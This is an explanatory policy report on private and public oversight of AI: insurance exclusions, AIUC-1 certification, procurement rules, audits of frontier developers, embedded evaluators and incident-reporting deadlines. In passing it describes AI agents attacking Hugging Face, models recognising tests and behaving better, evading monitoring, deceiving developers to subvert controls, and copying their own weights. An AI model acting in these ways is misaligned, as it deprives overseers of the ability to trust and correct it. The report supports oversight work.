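Until recently, most US liability policies did not mention AI, so insurers could end up paying for AI-related losses that they had never priced. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. (It has no connection with the body behind ISO/IEC 42001.)

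Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms of generative AI exclusion. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which includes any trained machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code. If a manufacturer's chatbot gave a customer the wrong assembly instructions and someone got hurt, an insurer could invoke a bodily injury exclusion to deny the claim.

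The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of other people's money. Cyber insurance may not cover the excluded losses. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, it may pay when attackers use AI against a company, but it generally does not cover a company whose own AI defames someone.

Nobody has published a count of policies that contain the new exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, helped write the exclusion forms but did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the forms, and predicted rapid adoption. She also saw reasons for insurers to hesitate, since customers who use AI throughout their business may dislike a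 policy that excludes it, and a competitor could cover the risk for a higher premium. Some British insurers are already writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

An insurance exclusion affects a provider indirectly, because a customer without cover may ask the provider to pay for any losses or may avoid using the model for risky tasks. The exclusion does not require an audit or stop anyone from buying the model, and the provider cannot remove it by making the model safer.

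### Cover in return for testing

A few insurers ask for evidence. Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025, requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* finds only early signs that insurers in general consider a company's AI practices before offering cover.

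AIUC-1 links testing and insurance more closely. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls. They address risks outside the scope of SOC 2, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

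Schellman describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The applicant first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in their safeguards and helps the applicant close them, then tests the agents with simulated attacks. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the applicant meets the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months between annual audits. The controls also require written plans for AI failures, including whom to notify, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

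ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. KPMG (2026) later announced that one of its systems had undergone more than 900 tests, though the number means little without the pass mark. KPMG's list of other certificate holders includes Harvey, which makes legal software, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

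AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. The strength of that incentive to certify carefully depends on AIUC's own share of the losses.

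Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it examines. By that standard, AIUC's testing deserves scrutiny too, although Desai's firm was the first to audit against AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is nonetheless gaining acceptance in the accounting profession. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

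### How an audit could change a premium

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects, its costs, and a margin in case its estimate is wrong. Suppose an insurer thinks an AI agent has between a 1% and a 5% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. Expected claims are then between $50,000 and $250,000 a year, and a cautious insurer will base its premium on a figure near the top of that range. An audit might show that the agent cannot make payments without human approval, and so reduce the upper estimate to 2%, or $100,000 a year in expected claims. The premium could then fall even if the agent itself had not changed.

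Auditing one customer does less to reduce the risk from faults that many customers share. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, it will see about ten claims in a typical year and can plan for them. If all 1,000 customers rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, it will see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which an AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

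To price these risks, insurers need to know how many AI systems are in use, how often they fail, what the failures cost, and which customers share a model. To justify a discount for audited systems, they also need to know whether those systems fail less often than others. Little of this information exists. Specialist insurers often decline to cover language models because they find the risks too unpredictable to price, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*.

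The available figures are of limited use to insurers. In a survey by Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. But one professional may serve hundreds of clients, so the survey cannot be used to calculate a claim rate. Another Gallagher study found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but many were patent or copyright disputes, which safety testing would not prevent. The incident reports that developers must file with US states could help, but the states exempt them from public records laws, so insurers will not normally see individual reports.

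### Government buyers

Government buyers set some of the firmest conditions, because their own rules can forbid them to use a product that doesn't meet those conditions. The main example is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. OpenAI lists special versions of ChatGPT and its API that meet FedRAMP's requirements. Texas has a similar scheme for state agencies, TX-RAMP, whose *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) covers Anthropic's Claude. Both schemes concern information security, so a model that gives dangerous advice could still pass.

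Federal rules on testing AI apply mainly to government agencies and reach providers through their contracts with those agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, and stop using it if it did not meet minimum practices, unless a senior official granted a waiver. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, called for contracts that let agencies monitor a system's performance and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

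Governments can also use their buying power for purposes other than safety. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks those terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

The EU and the UK have relied more on optional terms. The European Commission's model clauses for public AI contracts, updated in March 2025, cover testing, record-keeping, corrective action and audits, but public bodies don't have to use them. The British government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 is also non-binding. NHS England was more specific in April 2025. It told health providers to make sure that suppliers of AI tools that write up medical consultations meet its clinical safety standard, which requires a documented assessment of hazards to patients.

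### A hospital buys a chatbot

Suppose an American hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medication. A software company sells one that runs on an AI lab's general-purpose model. The usual certificates would cover the software company's security and management but not the quality of the chatbot's answers, so the hospital would have to ask for evidence of that separately.

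AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, mainly argues that tests of the underlying model alone cannot show whether the finished system has adequate controls. The paper concerns banks, but this argument also applies to hospitals. AIUC recommends keeping evidence of audit rights and of the provider's duty to announce changes, and reassessing the system after a material change, such as a new model version or new instructions to the model. The table adapts these ideas. Its time limits are illustrative, except for the 60-day limit, which comes from US health privacy law.

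| Clause | What the hospital could require | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 documents that state their scope; outside tests of the finished chatbot on medication questions; new tests after each material change | The hospital, by refusing to launch, withholding payment or suing; its insurer, if the policy makes testing a condition of cover |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of any dangerously wrong answer, including near misses and faults found by other customers | The hospital, under the contract; for breaches of patient data, also the federal health department, because the law requires the supplier to notify the hospital within 60 days |
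| Suspension or rollback | A right to switch the chatbot off at once without penalty; 30 days' notice of a new version; return to the earlier version within four hours | The hospital can suspend its own use; for rollback it depends on the supplier, and can claim damages or end the contract if the supplier fails |

Rollback is the hardest promise to keep, because the software company cannot restore an earlier model if the laboratory has retired it. The company would need a matching promise from the laboratory, and the hospital has no contract with the laboratory. Patients are not usually parties to the hospital's contract with the software company, so a patient harmed by a wrong answer would normally have to sue under general liability law.

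A single hospital may also lack the bargaining power to get these terms, though hospitals that buy jointly would have a better chance.

### Can private demand replace law?

Private demand has some advantages over legislation. A buyer can add a clause in weeks, while the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. A contract can also bind a small software company that falls below every threshold in the state laws, and it can address the exact system in use. Insurers could help buyers by reviewing audit reports, since a company that insures hundreds of businesses can afford experts to read them.

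However, buyers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. Suppose $2 million of testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which customers would bear only $1 million. The testing would be worthwhile for society, but customers would not pay for it even if they acted together. In the July attack, Hugging Face was harmed as a target of OpenAI's agents, so clauses in OpenAI's customer contracts would not have protected it. Such clauses would not protect most victims of the catastrophes that the state laws address, either.

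Liability insurance cannot close this gap without law, because an insurer pays for harm to outsiders only when the policyholder is legally liable, and only up to the policy's limit. If courts do not hold providers responsible for a type of harm, liability insurers have no financial reason to demand an audit that would prevent it.

Most buyers also cannot judge an audit report. Desai warns that customers may read a narrow favourable report as a broader endorsement. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. A hospital with no AI specialists may not be able to interpret the answers. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses both the agent to certify and the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. If buyers cannot distinguish a strict audit from a lenient one, a vendor gains little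 by paying for the strict one.

Financial auditors answer to a public regulator, the PCAOB, whereas AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Law can also give buyers information they could not get on their own. Any hospital will be able to read the redacted reports from the Illinois audits, for example, but it will still need its own evidence that a chatbot answers medication questions safely.

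## What does an independent audit of an AI developer involve?

An audit of an AI developer starts with choosing an auditor and criteria, moves on to gathering evidence inside the company, and ends with a published report. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Auditors there will check whether a developer has followed the state's rules and its own frontier AI framework, but they will not have to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outside researchers work inside their companies under private agreements. These researchers study the models more closely than Illinois requires, but the companies still control much of what they can see and publish.

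### Choosing the auditor and the criteria

Under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The auditor must be demonstrably competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

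These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor that owns shares in the developer or earns a bonus for a clean report, but they do less about subtler ones. A developer can hire the same firm every year, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A safety researcher could leave the developer in March and audit it in April, provided the report disclosed the conflict. The developer could also approach several firms and hire the one that seemed easiest to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

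The auditor then needs criteria, which in Illinois are one section of the act and, through it, the developer's own framework. The section lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It does not prescribe how strict the developer must be on any of them.

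Auditing developers against their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer's framework promises to hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another's promises only to "consider further safeguards" in that case. The second developer could release a dangerous model after a short meeting and still receive a clean audit report. If the first held back the same model but missed one of the many tests it had promised, the audit could describe that lapse in public.

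The audit is also limited to the act's section on frameworks and transparency. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find that a developer complied in full even if it had failed to report an incident to the state, unless the failure also broke its framework. A thorough auditor might still notice the failure, because frameworks must explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

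A common safety standard would solve some of these problems, but researchers may not know enough to write one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the audits people are discussing. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of this, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. These gaps are a serious objection to any audit that promises to certify a model as safe. They matter less when the auditor only checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which is mostly what Illinois requires.

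### Access and evidence

The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and keep them confidential, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Such rules could make the work very slow, and the act does not say who settles a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. It also refers only to "materials" and gives auditors no express right to interview staff or test a model. Yet the audit report must assess whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority, which an auditor can hardly judge from documents alone.

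METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has used this sort of evidence to review Anthropic's risk reports. In a 2025 review, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

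A company can't easily tailor documents written before an audit, but it may choose which ones to hand over. Written answers are easier to quote and check, though the company has time to polish them. Employees may hold back in interviews if they fear their managers. But they can mention problems the auditor didn't know to ask about, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

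Auditors can also test the model, which gives them evidence that doesn't rely on what people tell them. Until recently, companies often gave outside testers only the final version, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes three problems with this. Some of the worst failures may happen while the company is using an earlier version internally. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring software covers every internal use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

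### Findings, report and publication

The auditor must then decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Illinois act does not define this phrase, so two competent auditors could apply it differently. A developer that ran 19 of 20 promised tests has arguably complied if the missing test repeated an earlier one, but this is less clear if the missing test was the only one that checked whether the model would help with biological weapons.

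Where there are material deviations from the rules, the report must describe them, give the reasons for them, and make any recommendations for improvement. It must also:

- assess the developer's internal controls in detail
- name the people who took part in the audit
- disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- explain the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- carry the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

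The explanation of the method may be one of the most useful parts for readers, because the auditor can use it to record that the developer refused a request. Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication. This is fair to the company, but it also allows private negotiation over the wording, and readers will not know what the first draft said.

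The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

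The act leaves unclear whether officials can demand the full report. It gives them access on request, but "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests that legislators expected the state to hold some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist if a court asks for it.

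A dispute over METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can affect what readers learn. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, corrected the misleading impression. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

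METR's own report, published in November, also contained redactions, and a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain them. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up their work. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a parliamentary committee cannot see the evidence, the public has to trust METR's competence and honesty.

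### After the report

The Illinois act does not require a developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations or prove that it has fixed a fault. The main follow-up is the next annual audit, and the act does not require a new one after a major release or a serious incident. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, since the 30 days run from when the developer receives the report.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A developer can be sued for breaking its own framework, and a published deviation would be an obvious basis for a suit. The developer could also weaken the framework so that the same conduct no longer counts as a deviation in next year's audit. It would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so critics could at least compare the two versions.

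### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" can involve anything from reading a few documents to spending months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a particular audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
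|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies | Some non-public information | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More non-public information, about the company as well as its models | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
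| AAL-3 | Less than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor allows for a company that is trying to deceive it | As for AAL-3, with enough verification to expose deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

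Suppose a developer states that none of its models has tried to evade monitoring during internal use. An auditor at AAL-1 might test one model for this behaviour and read the company's description of its monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect logs, interview engineers, and check whether the monitoring covers every internal use. Neither auditor could rule out that someone had deleted the most damaging logs. Ruling that out at AAL-4 would require a way to prove that the records were complete.

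The Illinois act does not specify an assurance level. It requires auditors to assess internal controls across the company, which resembles AAL-2, but does not specify how much of the company's information they must verify for themselves. A company could therefore comply with an audit that accepts much of that information without checking it.

The paper proposing the scale has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which all evaluate AI systems and could gain work if audits became common. This interest is not a reason to reject the levels, because they mostly make it harder for an evaluator to exaggerate what it has checked.

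### The EU's external evaluations and self-assessments

The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluation of models, but not an audit of the company. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It also agrees to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, so that they can look for risks that earlier tests missed.

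A provider may skip outside testing before release if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This second exemption is likely to matter most for unusual risks that few people know how to test, which are also the risks for which a second opinion would be most valuable.

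The EU and Illinois approaches would catch different failures. An outside evaluator in the EU might discover that a new model can plan a cyberattack. An Illinois auditor need not test for that, but might discover that managers approved a release without the safety review the developer had promised in its framework, which a test of the model would not reveal.

The AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems is usually a self-assessment rather than an independent audit. The act lists eight areas of high-risk use, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and in seven of them the provider carries out the assessment itself. The maker of a tool for ranking job applicants, for instance, will check its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the act. It will then sign a declaration that the system complies and attach the CE mark, the EU's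 sign of conformity.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A provider of a biometric system can assess itself only if it fully follows recognised technical standards. Otherwise, it needs an assessment by an independent body that a national authority has approved. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which usually involves an outside body.

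Self-assessment costs less and does not leave products waiting for scarce assessors. The provider is also legally responsible for its declaration, and authorities can ask for the documents later. But a recruitment company that has misunderstood the rules on bias is likely to repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

### Outside researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to a deep audit in 2026 was "embedded evaluation", in which outside researchers work inside a company for weeks or months. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to set up such a programme, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

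On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

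OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The terms vary considerably.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
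| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
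| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its behaviour and monitoring | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, with their raw reasoning | One report, subject to redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
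| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential that Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can say how this affects its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered.

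Conversations with staff are more restricted. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot access the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused a confirmation, but not the fault itself.

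Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results. The public may therefore learn least about the models that most concern Apollo, those used inside the company long before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of OpenAI's structure. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

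Von Arx complained to NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

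Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports the critics on this point. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

These arrangements are better described as deep external evaluations than as audits, because the evaluators answer specific research questions and do not check the whole company against agreed criteria. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. The difference may not matter for the White House accord's December deadline for hiring an auditor, because Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with external "auditors or evaluators".

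### Can outsiders chosen by the company do the job?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and its critics agree that the current arrangement is a weakness. A company that pays its evaluator can reward a lenient one with more work, and experiments on auditor pay in another industry suggest that this affects what auditors report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a broader interest in the industry's success.

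Transluce avoids the problem of fees by accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. But it still depends on OpenAI to approve the staff it sends and to grant any requests for more access. The two organisations also hope to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer even if it is unpaid.

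Transluce addresses its dependence on OpenAI by publishing what it asked for, what the company refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes undue pressure easier to see but doesn't remove the dependence. A regulator would reduce it by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois could collect such a levy, since it already charges large developers for the cost of running its act, but its legislators let developers choose and pay their own auditors.

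There are also few qualified auditors. The same few organisations appear repeatedly, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding is now arriving quickly. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. People with the right experience will take longer to find, and many of them work for the developers.

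The shortage may be manageable in Illinois at first, because few companies meet the act's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The act also lets an audit firm contract outside specialists, so an accounting firm could examine a developer's controls while a group like Apollo examined the technical evidence. If many governments required audits at once, developers might have to wait for a good auditor or settle for a poor one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

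Developers can reasonably worry about security, because an auditor with copies of their secrets gives attackers another target and may have weaker defences than they do. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its public infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security.

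Auditors can reduce this danger by working on the developer's premises and equipment, so that secrets need not leave the building. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. But an auditor who relies on a summary has to trust the AI that wrote it, and tighter secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work.

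Nobody accredits auditors of frontier developers. Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, has drawn attention to this gap, but has a commercial interest in how it is filled because Schellman sells audits of AI systems. The Illinois act requires auditors to be competent but creates no register of approved auditors and no body to inspect their work. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where the standards offer little guidance on how to examine an AI model. A developer that hires a weak auditor might learn of the problem only if the attorney general challenged the audit.

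Brundage and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is an accreditation programme, run by the evaluation field, with different grades and specialties. The second is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. AEF-1, an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a more modest step that sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. AEF-1 can help readers judge whether an evaluator had enough freedom, but it does not certify the evaluator's competence.

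Accrediting auditors too early could do harm. Cotra's point about immature science applies to auditors as much as to developers, because an accreditation body has to decide which methods count as good practice. If it approved today's tests and models then learned to recognise them, accredited auditors could keep issuing reassuring reports with official backing. The body could reduce that risk by revising its approved methods often and requiring auditors to disclose which tests they used.

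## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

AI developers in the EU and three American states mainly have to report events that have already caused serious harm. Deadlines range from 24 hours, when lives are in immediate danger, to 15 days. The reports go to a regulator or state agency, which generally keeps them confidential. The rules differ most over the theft of a model's weights. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report a theft within five days, but the state laws require a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

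### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

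These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. It may send an incomplete first report and add to it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025), so an unfinished investigation does not excuse missing the deadline.

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient dies. The act would apply even if heavy traffic contributed, because it also covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The provider would have at most ten days to report. Those days can start when the deployer, here the ambulance service, learns of the incident, so the provider needs its customers to tell it about incidents quickly.

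Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it seems to bind nobody yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems without changing that date, so no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest. When the AI Office receives a report from a provider it supervises, it must promptly inform the authority in the provider's home country.

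The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission (2025) published a draft and took comments until November of that year. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one by early December. Providers still have time to wait for it, but they will need it because the act does not specify, for example, how bad an injury must be to count as "serious harm" to health.

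### General-purpose models in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a duty to report since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice turns that phrase into deadlines for a first report:

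- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, with fields that match the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

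The five-day category goes further than the act. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four kinds of serious incident in the act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft that harmed nobody is not a serious incident. The AI Office might reply that losing a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, but the act does not settle the question.

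### California, New York and Illinois

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, it covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
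- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

State laws require a developer to report even a single injury if someone stole the model's weights or the developer lost control of the model. In most other cases, the harm must be catastrophic as the laws define it, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a patient dies after a chatbot tells them to take a fatal dose of a drug, the developer doesn't have to report the death to the states, because nobody stole the model and the developer did not lose control of it. The EU's Code would require a report within ten days.

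California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If engineers found strong evidence on a Monday and managers confirmed it that Friday, the Illinois deadline would probably fall on Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that it only discovered the incident on Friday.

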